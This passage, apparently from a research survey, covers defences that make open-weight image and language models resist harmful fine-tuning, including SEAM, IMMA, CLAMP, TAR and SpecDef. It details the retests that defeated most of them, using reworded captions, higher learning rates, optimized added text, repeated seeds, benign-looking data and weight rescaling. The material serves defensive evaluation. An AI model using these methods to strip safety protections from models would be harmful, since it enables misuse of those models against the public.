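The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same requests, and 4,000 benign examples from Alpaca. Before any attack, the defended model had nearly the same general ability as the original, averaging 50.8 percent on four tests compared with 51.6 percent. When the researchers removed the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged general ability, so this term causes the self-destruction.

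The trap seems fairly safe for honest users. Fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless requests about sensitive subjects left the model's general ability intact, and the model refused fewer harmless requests afterwards.

### SEAM on harms left out of the defence

To test transfer, Wang, Zhu and Wang built the defence from seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. The table shows the results at five learning rates. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score from 0 to 100, and general ability is average accuracy in percent.

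| Learning rate of the attack | Harmfulness, no defence | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, no defence | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 27.1 | 11.7 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Second | 78.5 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 47.7 |
| Third | 79.2 | 0.0 | 49.1 | 37.3 |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 0.0 | 48.8 | 33.7 |
| Highest | 77.5 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 26.6 |

SEAM was effective against strong attacks on categories it had not seen, but the weakest attack, at the lowest learning rate, succeeded. An attack succeeds by the researchers' criterion if the model's harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general ability stays above 30 percent. At the second learning rate, the model gave almost no harmful answers although it had lost only about three points of general ability, so self-destruction cannot fully explain its resistance. The unlearning term probably accounts for part of it.

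SEAM's attack data still came from BeaverTails. RepNoise also passed a test with unseen BeaverTails categories but failed on HEx-PHI, so SEAM's defence may depend on the style of one dataset.

SEAM's trap works against a new harm only if that harm's gradient points at least partly in the same direction as the gradients of the known harms. As an illustration, suppose a model has two weights, with a benign gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a known harmful gradient of $(-1, 0)$. Training on the known harm then raises the benign loss as fast as possible. Training on a new harm with gradient $(0, 1)$ leaves the benign loss unchanged to first order, and training on one with gradient $(0.6, 0.8)$ lowers it.

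SEAM trains the gradients to be opposed at the released weights, but they also have to stay opposed during an attack, and they can change direction as it moves the model away from those weights. Unless two gradients are exactly opposed, some small change to the weights lowers both losses at once. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned on Alpaca data mixed with harmful examples. When 20 percent of the data were harmful, the defended model's harmfulness was 9.5, compared with 76.6 without the defence, and its general ability was intact. The defence resisted the attack well but did not make the model self-destruct. Wang, Zhu and Wang say future work should examine attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities.

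### Image models and domains without data

Developers of image models face a similar problem when they want to release a model but keep others from using it in certain domains. *SOPHON* (2024) describes a method that makes a model hard to adapt to restricted tasks. In tests on seven restricted tasks and six network designs, fine-tuning a protected model took nearly as much work as training one from scratch, or more. The tests varied the fine-tuning method, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, so they are strong evidence that the protection holds under new training procedures for the restricted tasks, but not that it extends to tasks the developer didn't think to restrict.

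*Probe-Me-Not* (2024) deals with attackers who leave a released encoder unchanged and train their own classifier on its features. Its defence, EncoderLock, has supervised and unsupervised versions. Accuracy on the prohibited task was at most 17.89 percent across many designs of the attacker's classifier, while accuracy on the original task stayed above 99 percent. The defence also held when the attacker had the whole prohibited dataset instead of a tenth of it. Here too, the attacker's task is the one the defender prohibited.

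*Non-Transferable Learning* (2021) provides the most informative test for unnamed domains. Its source-only version uses data only from the permitted domain. It generates an artificial domain to stand in for all the others, and trains the model to do well on the permitted data and badly on the artificial data. The experiments used five collections of digit images, training on one and testing on the others. Accuracy fell on every collection outside the permitted one. In the largest drop, the accuracy of a model trained on digits with coloured backgrounds fell from 97.0 to 14.7 percent on plain handwritten digits, where guessing would give about 10 percent.

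So a defender can make a model fail on real domains without any data from them. But the test covered only the model as released, and an attacker who fine-tunes it might restore the lost accuracy. The method also blocks everything outside the permitted domain, which may suit a company that sells a classifier for one purpose. But the developer of a general language model cannot list the benign uses either, so a defence that treated every unfamiliar task as harmful would violate the trainability condition.

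### A bounded change, a shared invariance or a shared direction

Each condition replaces knowledge of the attacker's task with an assumption about what the attack does to the model.

| Method | Assumption about the attack | Data the defender needs | Furthest departure in the authors' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | It changes the weights only slightly | Text to forget, ordinary text | Harmless datasets |
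| ILU | It affects the model much as the chosen fine-tuning data would | Text to forget, ordinary text, one unrelated dataset | Harmless datasets |
| SDD | It damages ordinary text along with the old answers | Harmful requests, unrelated good answers | Another harmful dataset |
| SEAM | Its gradient opposes the benign gradient | Harmful answers, refusals, benign examples | Unseen categories of the same dataset |

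A defender can check two of these assumptions before release. To check the assumption of bounded change, the defender can run a few attacks and measure how far the weights move. To check SEAM's assumption, the defender can take any harmful dataset not used in the defence and compute the cosine between its gradient and the benign gradient, both at the released weights and at points along an attack. A cosine near zero would be a warning that the assumption may not hold. ILU's assumption has no comparable check, because the penalty on one dataset does not determine how the model responds to another.

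The assumption of bounded change is the clearest, but it is also the one attackers can most easily violate. Its advantage over the others is that, for a known harm, a defender can make the slope of a single loss small, which limits how much the first step of training on any data can lower that loss. If the harm is unknown, the defender has no loss to flatten and must rely on new harms resembling known ones, either in their gradients or in how the model learns them.

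## Tests in which the attacker departs from the defender's assumptions

The developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. In four studies from 2024 to 2026, researchers attacked published defences in ways the developers had not prepared for. They changed the attack data, the training procedure or the length of the attack, and one group searched for the strongest attack on each model. Nearly all the defences lost much of their protection.

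### IMMA, CLAMP and the attack they expect

Li and colleagues retested four immunization methods, changing one part of the attack at a time. IMMA, the oldest, is Zheng and Yeh's single-concept defence for image generators. CLAMP, from 2026, was designed to withstand thousands of steps of harmful training on image generators, image classifiers and language models. It is meant to make that training contractive, meaning roughly that successive steps pull the weights back towards the same region instead of carrying them on to the harmful goal. Chris Thomas, one of CLAMP's developers, also co-authored the retest. The other two methods are MIMA and the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues, which Li and colleagues call CondNum.

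For the image generators, the harmful task was to imitate the style of one of five artists: Vincent van Gogh, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin, Kilian Eng or Kelly McKernan. In the expected attack, which follows the original studies, the attacker fine-tunes Stable Diffusion with LoRA on 20 images that the same generator produced, with a caption that names the artist.

Whenever the researchers changed the attack on the immunized model, they made the same change to the attack on the undefended model. A lower SGR therefore means that the immunized model lost some of its advantage, not just that the new attack was stronger.

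### New images and captions for the same style

The first tests changed the attacker's data. The researchers took the 20 images from a different generator, or replaced the captions with descriptions of the style that leave out the artist's name. They also altered the pixels slightly, either at random or using changes computed from the released weights. The combined attack used the other generator's images, the new captions and the computed pixel changes. The table gives the SGR for two of the artists and the simple average over all five.

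| Change in the attack data | IMMA, average | IMMA, Eng | IMMA, McKernan | CLAMP, average | CLAMP, Eng | CLAMP, McKernan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 21.80 | 23.57 | 29.5 | 21.47 | 37.18 |
| Images from another generator | 13.3 | 10.28 | 12.15 | 21.3 | 11.34 | 29.88 |
| Captions without the artist's name | 9.1 | 11.84 | 9.26 | 23.6 | 16.56 | 32.91 |
| Random pixel changes | 16.3 | 13.50 | 21.95 | 26.3 | 20.24 | 34.01 |
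| Computed pixel changes | 12.6 | 11.15 | 16.27 | 23.5 | 17.38 | 33.44 |
| Combined | 6.2 | 6.80 | −1.53 | 15.5 | 6.40 | 31.92 |

Every change lowered the SGR for all five artists and both defences. Individual figures are uncertain; for Eng under IMMA, the results with the old and the new images each varied by more than five points between random seeds. But chance is unlikely to explain why all 50 comparisons came out the same way. The −1.53 for McKernan is about one standard deviation below zero, so it is safer to conclude that IMMA's protection had gone than that IMMA had started to help the attacker.

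CLAMP's SGR for McKernan was 31.92 after the combined attack, down from 37.18, but for Eng it lost about 70 percent of its protection. How well a defence copes with new data can thus depend heavily on the harmful task. An average over the five artists hides this difference, and an attacker who can choose the artist would benefit from it.

Captions mattered most for IMMA, and the researchers found a likely reason in its weights. In the layers that connect the caption to the image, IMMA amplified the protected artist's name by a factor of 58 to 111, other artists' names by 11 to 15, and random directions hardly at all. Much of what IMMA had learned was a reaction to a name, and Yoon and colleagues found the same weakness in unlearning, where suppression depended more on a question's wording than on its subject.

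These are still mild changes. The other generator received the same prompt as the first, and nobody fine-tuned on an artist's actual paintings.

### Changes in the training procedure

An attacker who keeps the defender's data can still change the training settings. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate to two higher values, IMMA's average SGR fell from 20.0 to 6.8 and then to 3.5, and CLAMP's fell from 29.5 to 20.6 and then to 9.2. The similarity that the attacker reached with the immunized models rose for every artist, while the similarity reached with the undefended model hardly changed, so the attacker lost almost nothing by raising the rate.

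Larger LoRA corrections had a similar but weaker effect. For McKernan, the largest corrections lowered the SGR from 23.57 to 13.17 with IMMA and from 37.18 to 29.69 with CLAMP. Rewriting the weights before training, without changing the model's outputs, lowered the average SGR over the five artists to about 8 with IMMA and about 10 with CLAMP.

MIMA did worse than either. Li and colleagues immunized the generator against four groups of two or three artists, and the attacker trained on all the styles in a group at once, as in the original tests. With the expected attack, the SGR averaged 20.77, close to what Zheng and Yeh had reported for pairs of styles. Captions without the artists' names lowered it to 8.20. With the highest learning rate it fell to −5.30, and for every artist in every group, the attacker came closer to the style with the immunized model than with the original.

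### Image classifiers

For classifiers, the attacker trains a linear probe on the features of a released network. The four harmful tasks were to recognize dishes, flowers, and car models, with car models counted as two tasks because they came from two photo collections. The table gives CondNum's SGR.

| Harmful task | Expected attack | Another optimizer | Computed pixel changes | Defence built on synthetic images |
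|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (Stanford Cars) | 20.99 | 14.54 | −2.25 | 6.71 |
| Cars (VMMRdb-196) | 35.58 | 10.09 | 26.55 | 6.45 |
| Dishes | 4.65 | 2.92 | 2.53 | – |
| Flowers | 5.61 | 0.93 | −1.43 | −4.98 |

CondNum gave little protection for dishes and flowers even against the attack it was designed to resist. The probe recognized 71.2 percent of the flowers with the immunized network and 75.2 percent with the original.

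The theory behind CondNum covers only ordinary gradient descent. A large condition number may not slow down an attacker whose optimizer adjusts the step size for each parameter separately.

The effect of the pixel changes also fits the theory. In the linear case, the condition number depends on both the attacker's inputs and the feature extractor, so an attacker who changes the inputs can partly offset the defender's changes to the extractor. CondNum concentrates the features of harmful images in fewer directions. On Stanford Cars, the effective number of directions was 2.02 in the original network, 1.49 after immunization, and 3.20 with the altered images.

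In the last column, the attacker uses the expected attack, but the defender's data have changed. The defender knew only the names of the classes and immunized the network with images from a generator. The attacker then trained on real photographs, and most of the protection was gone. This is close to the position of a real defender, who can name a harm but does not have the attacker's dataset. Because nothing else changes, the experiment is one of the cleanest tests of transfer to another dataset for the same harm.

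CLAMP also lost protection when the attacker altered the images. Its SGR fell from 38.1 to 17.0 on Stanford Cars and from 20.6 to 4.8 on flowers, and was −8.8 on the second car collection.

### CLAMP on language models

Li and colleagues also applied CLAMP to three language models with about two billion parameters or fewer. They split a set of harmful requests into separate parts for the defence, the attack and the final test. After the expected attack, the immunized models gave harmful answers to between 0.56 and 4.81 percent of the test requests, depending on the model and which of two moderation models graded the answers.

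The researchers then optimized a short piece of text against the immunized model and added it to the requests in the attacker's training data. The share of harmful answers rose to between 59.84 and 82.34 percent. The optimized text produced 45 to 67 percentage points more harmful answers than random text of the same length. Random text had a much smaller effect even when the researchers picked the best of many thousands of candidates.

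For one of the three models, the expected attack led to 1.2 percent harmful answers with CLAMP and, judging from its SGR of 79.6, only about 6 percent without it. The optimized text led to 59.8 percent with CLAMP and 57.8 percent without. For this model at least, the high SGR came from an attack that hardly worked even without CLAMP, and CLAMP gave no advantage against the attack that did work.

### Defenders who anticipate the change

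A defender could prepare for such changes in advance, and Li and colleagues tested this for captions with IMMA. They immunized the generator with five captions per artist instead of one, such as "A painting by" or "An oil painting by" followed by the artist's name. Then they attacked it with the same descriptions as before, which do not contain the name.

| Artist | One caption, expected attack | One caption, reworded attack | Five captions, expected attack | Five captions, reworded attack |
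|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 17.63 | 6.46 | 20.04 | 6.48 |
| Edlin | 18.62 | 8.98 | 17.17 | 10.00 |
| Eng | 21.80 | 11.84 | 19.37 | 12.80 |
| Kinkade | 18.43 | 9.13 | 15.23 | 4.41 |
| McKernan | 23.57 | 9.26 | 22.08 | 10.31 |

The extra captions made almost no difference. The average SGR against the reworded attack was 9.1 with one caption and 8.8 with five.

The attacker's description omits the artist's name, which all five of the defender's captions contain. IMMA could still learn to react to the name, and training on the extra variants did not require it to learn anything else. The features that all the variants share therefore matter more than the number of variants. Adding data has worked in other cases, when the added data covered the attacker's change. RepNoise blocked HEx-PHI after its developers added examples from HEx-PHI, and paraphrases in many different forms protected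 unlearned facts against similarly worded questions. Li and colleagues did not immunize with descriptions that omit the name. If they had, the informative test would have been an attack with yet another kind of description.

The researchers gave each caption to four of the 20 training images and ran IMMA on the mixture, which amounts to averaging over the captions, so the experiment also didn't test a worst-case objective. Group DRO would probably have had the same gap, though, because it only reweights the training captions, and all of them contain the name.

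Li and colleagues also tested a defender who knew the attacker's learning rate exactly, immunizing the generator with the first of the two higher rates and attacking it with the same rate. Knowing the rate did not help either method. The average SGR was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, compared with 6.8 and 20.6 when the defender had assumed the lower rate.

The paper attributes its results to the defences overfitting to the attack they simulate. That explanation is consistent with the results for captions and synthetic images, but less so with those for the learning rate, because a defence that only overfits should recover once it trains against the right attack. The faster attack may be too strong for these two methods, in which case simulating more varied attackers would not solve the problem either.

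### Earlier retests of RepNoise and TAR

Doubts about such defences go back to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a study of two language-model defences, RepNoise and TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the developers' own attacks, with small changes, on the protected models the developers had published. Their results contrast with the conclusion of Tamirisa and colleagues, in the TAR paper, that their method was the first to be robust under the attacks they considered.

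The smallest change was to repeat an attack. RepNoise's original test code went through the attack data in a fixed order, so every run had the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times. At the two higher learning rates of the original study, the most harmful of the five runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. They did the same with three attacks on TAR's biosecurity model. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought accuracy on hazardous questions to about 45 percent. When repeated, the most successful of the five runs exceeded 60 percent for each attack, not far below the original model's accuracy.

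The original results all fell within the range of the new ones, so the developers had not reported anything false. But they had sampled one result from a wide distribution, and an attacker can repeat the attack several times and keep the best result.

The attacks also became more reliable when the researchers replaced the developers' training code with a widely used software library, and when they changed the learning-rate schedule. The effect of the schedule helps explain how TAR worked. In the attacks that TAR resisted, the first steps produced extremely large gradients, and the resulting jumps in the weights probably damaged the model. With the other schedule, the jumps did not occur and the attacker's loss fell smoothly. TAR had apparently made the start of training unstable without removing the capability the attacker wanted.

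In one test, Qi and colleagues changed the attacker's data, fine-tuning the TAR model on biology texts that TAR's training had used as examples of harmless knowledge to preserve. This restored most of the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions, although a moderator inspecting the data would have found ordinary biology.

In an early version of the TAR model, some of the hazardous knowledge was accessible without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25 percent when the questions were given as plain text, but more than 45 percent when they were formatted as a chat and a person or another language model extracted the answer from its reply. The developers later found that biology texts had contaminated the data meant to preserve general ability, and released a corrected version without this weakness.

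The corrected version often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It also solved only 4.8 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. It gave harmful answers to 18.8 percent of the HEx-PHI requests, up from 4.3 percent, so protecting one kind of knowledge had made the model less likely to refuse other harmful requests.

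Qi and colleagues do not conclude that such defences are worthless, but recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand and then search that range thoroughly. They base this on the certification of safes, where one common rating means that an expert with a limited set of burglary tools failed to open the safe within 15 minutes.

### Longer training

An attacker can depart from the defender's assumptions just by continuing the same attack for longer, with the same data and settings. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues sorted 15 defences by the kind of attacker each one assumes. Some assume a small change in the weights or activations, and others a short simulated attack. A third kind removes information from the activations on harmful text as they are when the defence is applied, and a fourth, which includes SEAM and SDD, relies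 on a link between harmful and benign training. In all 15, the defender trains the protection into the weights in advance, and nothing maintains it during the attack. The researchers predicted that an attacker who trains for long enough will leave the range the defence covers.

To test this, they applied six of the defences to each of four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. The six were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, SDD, sharpness-aware unlearning, and CTRAP, which simulates one harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token. The attacker fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, each time making three passes over 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. The researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each of these 72 attacks. For harmfulness they used StrongREJECT, a grading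 model that scores from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request.

All 72 attacks left the model more harmful than it had been at release, by 0.372 on average. This is weak evidence against the defences, since a model could end up more harmful than it started even if its defence slowed the attack considerably. Stronger evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. In most of the 72 attacks, harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same time as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the attack much either.

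Some successful attacks also reduced the model's general ability. With CTRAP on Zephyr-7B, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while average accuracy on four general tests fell from 57.4 to 50.1 percent. With VAA on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness reached only 0.241, but accuracy fell from 45.5 to 25.5 percent. Other attacks did not reduce general ability. With Vaccine on Llama-2, for example, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability improved.

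The one clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. This could count in favour of a worst-case objective, since VAA uses group DRO, but the defended Zephyr was already much weaker at release, with 42.5 percent accuracy against 66.4 percent for the undefended model, and a less capable model is also less useful to an attacker. On Llama-3.1, VAA's result was similar to those of the other five.

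Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed and used only one harmful dataset. They also had to adapt sharpness-aware unlearning from hazardous biology to the harmful answers in BeaverTails. Three passes are a limited attack, so a defence that survived them might fail after more.

The defender and the attacker in this study used different examples from BeaverTails, so the defences weakened without any change in the kind of data. If an attacker can do this much training, it hardly matters whether the defences would have generalised to a new dataset or a new harm.

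### The search for the strongest attack in TAMPERBENCH

The studies so far changed the attack by hand, but Hossain and colleagues automated the search in TAMPERBENCH. They tested 21 open-weight language models, five with a published defence, against nine kinds of attack. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, for instance in several languages or with examples that imitate adversarial prompts. Two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one changes its internal activations while it answers.

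For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, and the benchmark kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those within its 10 percent limit on lost general ability. A model's final score is its worst result over the nine attacks, which is the closest any of the tests comes to a worst-case measure. Without the limit, the search would have selected an attack on Qwen3-8B that reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 percent.

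All 21 models reached a worst score above 0.74. The attacks that imitate adversarial prompts were usually the strongest, and one of them gave the highest score for 14 models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so. In a smaller search on two larger models, ordinary harmful fine-tuning with LoRA produced scores of 0.86 for the model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 for the one with 70 billion, so their size did not protect them.

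Among the five published defended models, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR had the lowest worst-case score, 0.12 below that of the undefended model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the undefended model. About eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The next best was CRL, which trains the model to keep its activations on harmful text apart from those on harmless text. CRL preserved the model's general ability and reduced average harmfulness after fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did not change average harmfulness after malicious attacks.

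Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences themselves on three models. They come out in roughly this order:

1. TAR lowered the average score over the malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it did nothing for the other two models.
2. Booster, CRL, SDD and a method called RSN-Tune stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two chat models.
3. T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers, and another method, CTRL, reduced the two Llama models to between 7 and 9 percent on MMLU-Pro, from between 38 and 46 percent. Attackers still reached an average of 0.70 or more.

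The comparison could be unfair to methods whose developers had a weaker attacker in mind. The researchers therefore designed a short attack in which only 2 percent of the data were harmful, and tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against it. This helped in some cases. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B both scored 0.56 after the weak attack, whereas with Booster the first scored only 0.07 and the second 0.41. But under the full attack, every configuration scored at least 0.82. Booster can be useful to a provider who limits how long customers train and filters out most of the harmful data, but it offers almost no protection once the weights are public.

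The benchmark changes the kind of attack, the data and the settings together, and reports the worst result. That is the right figure for deciding whether to release a model, but it is less useful for studying transfer. It does not show whether a defence failed because the data were new or because the search found better settings for familiar data.

### Which departures the tests cover

The table compares the studies by the four degrees of departure from the defender's data. "Mixed" means a study includes such a departure but does not separate its effect from those of other changes.

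| Test | New samples, same dataset | Another dataset, same harm | Another harm | Benign-looking data | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, image generators | Mixed | Yes | No | No | Learning rate, size of LoRA correction, rewritten weights |
| Li and colleagues, classifiers | No | Yes | No | No | Optimizer, learning rate |
| Li and colleagues, language models | Yes | No | No | No | Added text in the requests |
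| Qi and colleagues, RepNoise | No | No | No | No | Random seed, software |
| Qi and colleagues, TAR | No | No | No | Yes | Random seed, software, learning-rate schedule, test format |
| Zloczower and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Length of training, learning rate |
| Hossain and colleagues | Mixed | Mixed | No | Yes | Kind of attack, search over settings |

The column for another harm is empty because only developers, including those of RepNoise and SEAM, have run such tests, on their own methods. An independent group could repeat these tests with the published models, but it would have to use an attack that the defence resists on the defender's own data, and change only the harm. If the defence already fails on that data, as it did in most of the long attacks of Zloczower and colleagues, its failure on a new harm would not show whether its protection transfers.

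No study has yet tested a worst-case objective over harmful tasks against an attacker who departs from the defender's assumptions. VAA and sharpness-aware unlearning optimize for a worst case, but not over harmful tasks.

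## What can be proved about resistance to every attacker

Testing can show that a defended model is weak, because one successful attack is enough, but only a proof covering a whole family of attacks could show that the model will withstand attacks nobody has tried. So far, researchers have proved more about why such guarantees are hard to obtain than about the resistance of any real model.

### Robust certificates

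In their 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues define a certificate as a lower bound on recovery time, the number of training steps an attacker needs to reach a chosen loss. The defender computes some quantity $\gamma(\theta)$ from the released model, and a function $B$ turns it into a number of steps. For a family $\mathfrak{A}$ of attacks, the certificate has to satisfy

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; \mathcal{A}),$$

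where the right-hand side is the shortest recovery time of any attack in the family. If the family contains a single attack, the certificate is attack-relative. A robust certificate covers a larger family, so it has to hold for the fastest attack in it.

Suppose three attacks on a model succeed after 60, 400 and 900 steps. A lower bound of 300 steps is a correct attack-relative certificate for the second attack, but a robust certificate for all three can be at most 60 steps. Experiments cannot establish a lower bound for every possible attack, because each successful attack gives only an upper limit on the shortest recovery time.

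The inequality must also hold for every model and every attack dataset in a class that the defender states in advance. To cover a task family, this class would have to contain all the datasets the attacker may choose from. The attack family can also be broad, and may include attackers who rewrite the weights before training. The certificate counts only the training steps that follow, so a guarantee about the total effort of an attack must also include the rewriting. The lower bounds behind BECON are narrow by this standard, because they hold only under idealized assumptions.

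### Function-preserving rescaling

Two models can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. For example, if a model computes $f(x) = abx$ with parameters $a$ and $b$, multiplying $a$ by a nonzero number $\alpha$ and dividing $b$ by $\alpha$ leaves the product unchanged. No test of the model's outputs can detect the change, but gradient descent now moves at a different speed.

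For example, suppose that an attacker wants the product to be 1 and minimizes $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. If the weights start at $a = b = 0.1$, one step raises the product from 0.01 to about 0.012. With $\alpha = 10$, the weights start at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.01$. The product is still 0.01, but one step raises it to about 0.109, an increase almost 50 times as large. The slope with respect to $b$ is proportional to $a$, so a larger $a$ makes $b$ move faster.

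The general rule takes three lines to derive. Let $A$ be an invertible matrix for which $\mathcal{L}(A\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ at every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$A^\top \nabla \mathcal{L}(A\theta) = \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}(A\theta) = A^{-\top} \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Now run gradient descent from the rescaled weights $\theta'_0 = A\theta_0$, with steps $\theta'_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta'_t)$. To compare these steps with ordinary training, translate them back into the original coordinates by setting $\theta_t = A^{-1}\theta'_t$:

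$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta P\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t), \qquad P = A^{-1}A^{-\top}.$$

The matrix $P$ is a *preconditioner*, which stretches or shrinks the gradient before each step. In the example, $A$ has diagonal entries $10$ and $1/10$, so $P$ has diagonal entries $1/100$ and $100$. Rescaling has the same effect as training $a$ with a hundredth of the learning rate and $b$ with a hundred times the learning rate.

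Language models allow the same change. Each attention layer contains a query matrix and a key matrix, and the model's output depends on them only through their product, so multiplying the query matrix by $\alpha$ and dividing the key matrix by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. This takes one pass over these matrices and no data. Similar rewriting also removed much of the protection from the image generators that Li and colleagues tested.

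The formula for $P$ is exact only for plain gradient descent, and optimizers that adapt the step size for each parameter need a separate analysis. Rescaling makes no difference to an attacker who freezes the rescaled matrices and trains other parameters, provided the loss depends on those parameters as it did before rescaling.

### The fastest version sets the ceiling

Many measurements of a model stay the same when someone rescales its weights. They include its harmful score before an attack, its accuracy on hazardous questions and the mutual information between its outputs and the right answers. If $\gamma$ is such a measure, a certificate based on it gives every rescaled version the same bound. That bound has to be true for all of them, including the fastest to train:

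$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{g} \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g(\theta); \mathcal{A}),$$

where $T_g(\theta)$ runs over the rescaled versions of $\theta$. A measure that rescaling leaves unchanged can therefore guarantee no more than the recovery time of the fastest version.

This ceiling matters because some versions of a safe-looking model can be trained quickly. Rosati and colleagues show this for mutual information with a small example. The input $X$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, the right answer is $Y = X$, and the model outputs $aX$, where $a$ starts at 0. Its initial output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, and one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, where the loss is zero. If a class of models includes this one, and the attack family includes this attack, no certificate based on mutual information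 alone can guarantee that an attack needs more than one step.

RepNoise trains a model so that harmful text produces only noise, in the hope that this leaves an attacker little to work with. The small model shows that this is not guaranteed, because an attacker needs a way to change the output in the right direction, and that can remain even when the output reveals nothing.

Resistance also depends on how the defender removes the information. A model that computes $abX$ outputs zero at both $(a,b) = (0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. From $(0,1)$, one gradient step reaches $(1,1)$ and solves the task. At $(0,0)$, the slopes in $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so gradient descent never moves. An attacker could probably escape from $(0,0)$ by changing the weights slightly before training.

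Rosati and colleagues found large effects of rescaling in trained networks as well. They made BERT-Tiny unlearn how to distinguish two categories of news, and an attack took 280 steps to restore the ability. After they rescaled the unlearned model without changing its outputs, the same attack took 25 steps. This comparison comes from a single run.

In another experiment, they attached a small trainable part to a frozen language model, Pythia-160M, and set it to output zero for every input. They made 14 versions that differed only in a hidden scale $s$. At $s = 1$, the median attack learned to sort news with 70 percent accuracy in one step. At $s = 0.02$ it took 306 steps, and at $s = 0.015$ no run succeeded within 500. But for any $s$ above zero, an attacker can exactly cancel the scaling by multiplying the learning rate by $1/s^2$, so the small scales slowed only attackers who kept the learning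 rate fixed.

Information about harmful data in the weights does not guarantee fast recovery either. If a model trains on one harmful example early on and many harmless ones afterwards, the harmful example may have little visible effect on its outputs, even though it could still be inferred from the exact weights. Recovery then takes longer than if the harmful example had come last. Experiments with Pythia-160M showed a similar trend when researchers varied only when the model trained on a fixed block of target data.

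A certificate would therefore have to limit what an attack can achieve at every step. Rosati and colleagues prove a bound of the opposite kind. If small weight changes can still move the outputs far enough in the useful direction throughout the attack, and the learning rate is suitable, then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}^* \le (1 - \eta\mu)^t \big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big),$$

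where $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $\mu$ measures how effective those changes are. This gives a number of steps that is enough for the attacker. For a guarantee, the defender needs a number that is not enough, for every attack in the family, even though the model's internal features change during training.

### Spectral reparameterization

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses rescaling as a defence. Its method, SpecDef, leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes the loss so steep in some directions that ordinary learning rates no longer work.

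SpecDef starts by factoring a weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the singular values, which show how strongly $W$ stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the $k$ largest singular values by a large number $\alpha$, giving $\tilde{\Sigma}$, and inserts an extra layer $C$ that cancels the change:

$$W' = U\tilde{\Sigma}V^\top, \qquad C = U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^\top, \qquad CW' = W.$$

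An example with a single weight shows why this disturbs training. If the weight is 2 and $\alpha = 1000$, SpecDef replaces it with a weight of 2,000 followed by a weight of 0.001. The output is the same, but adding 0.001 to the second weight now doubles the output.

Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss that grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix. The bound includes factors for the data, the other layers and the alignment between them, and it is useless if the alignment is zero. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss diverges when the learning rate exceeds $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature. The defender makes this singular value so large that any stable learning rate is too small for the updates to have an effect.

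Unlike the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues, SpecDef uses no harmful data, so it has no dataset to overfit to, and the problem of transfer to a new harmful task does not arise in the usual form. However, it blocks harmless fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues leave to future work a version that slows training only on particular data. Their later paper on information removal cites *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026).

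Rosati and colleagues derive the step counts in SpecDef's theory from upper bounds on the error that remains after a given number of steps. These bounds show how many steps are sufficient for an attack, but a faster attack may exist, so the theory does not certify that SpecDef resists every attacker.

### SpecDef against ordinary fine-tuning

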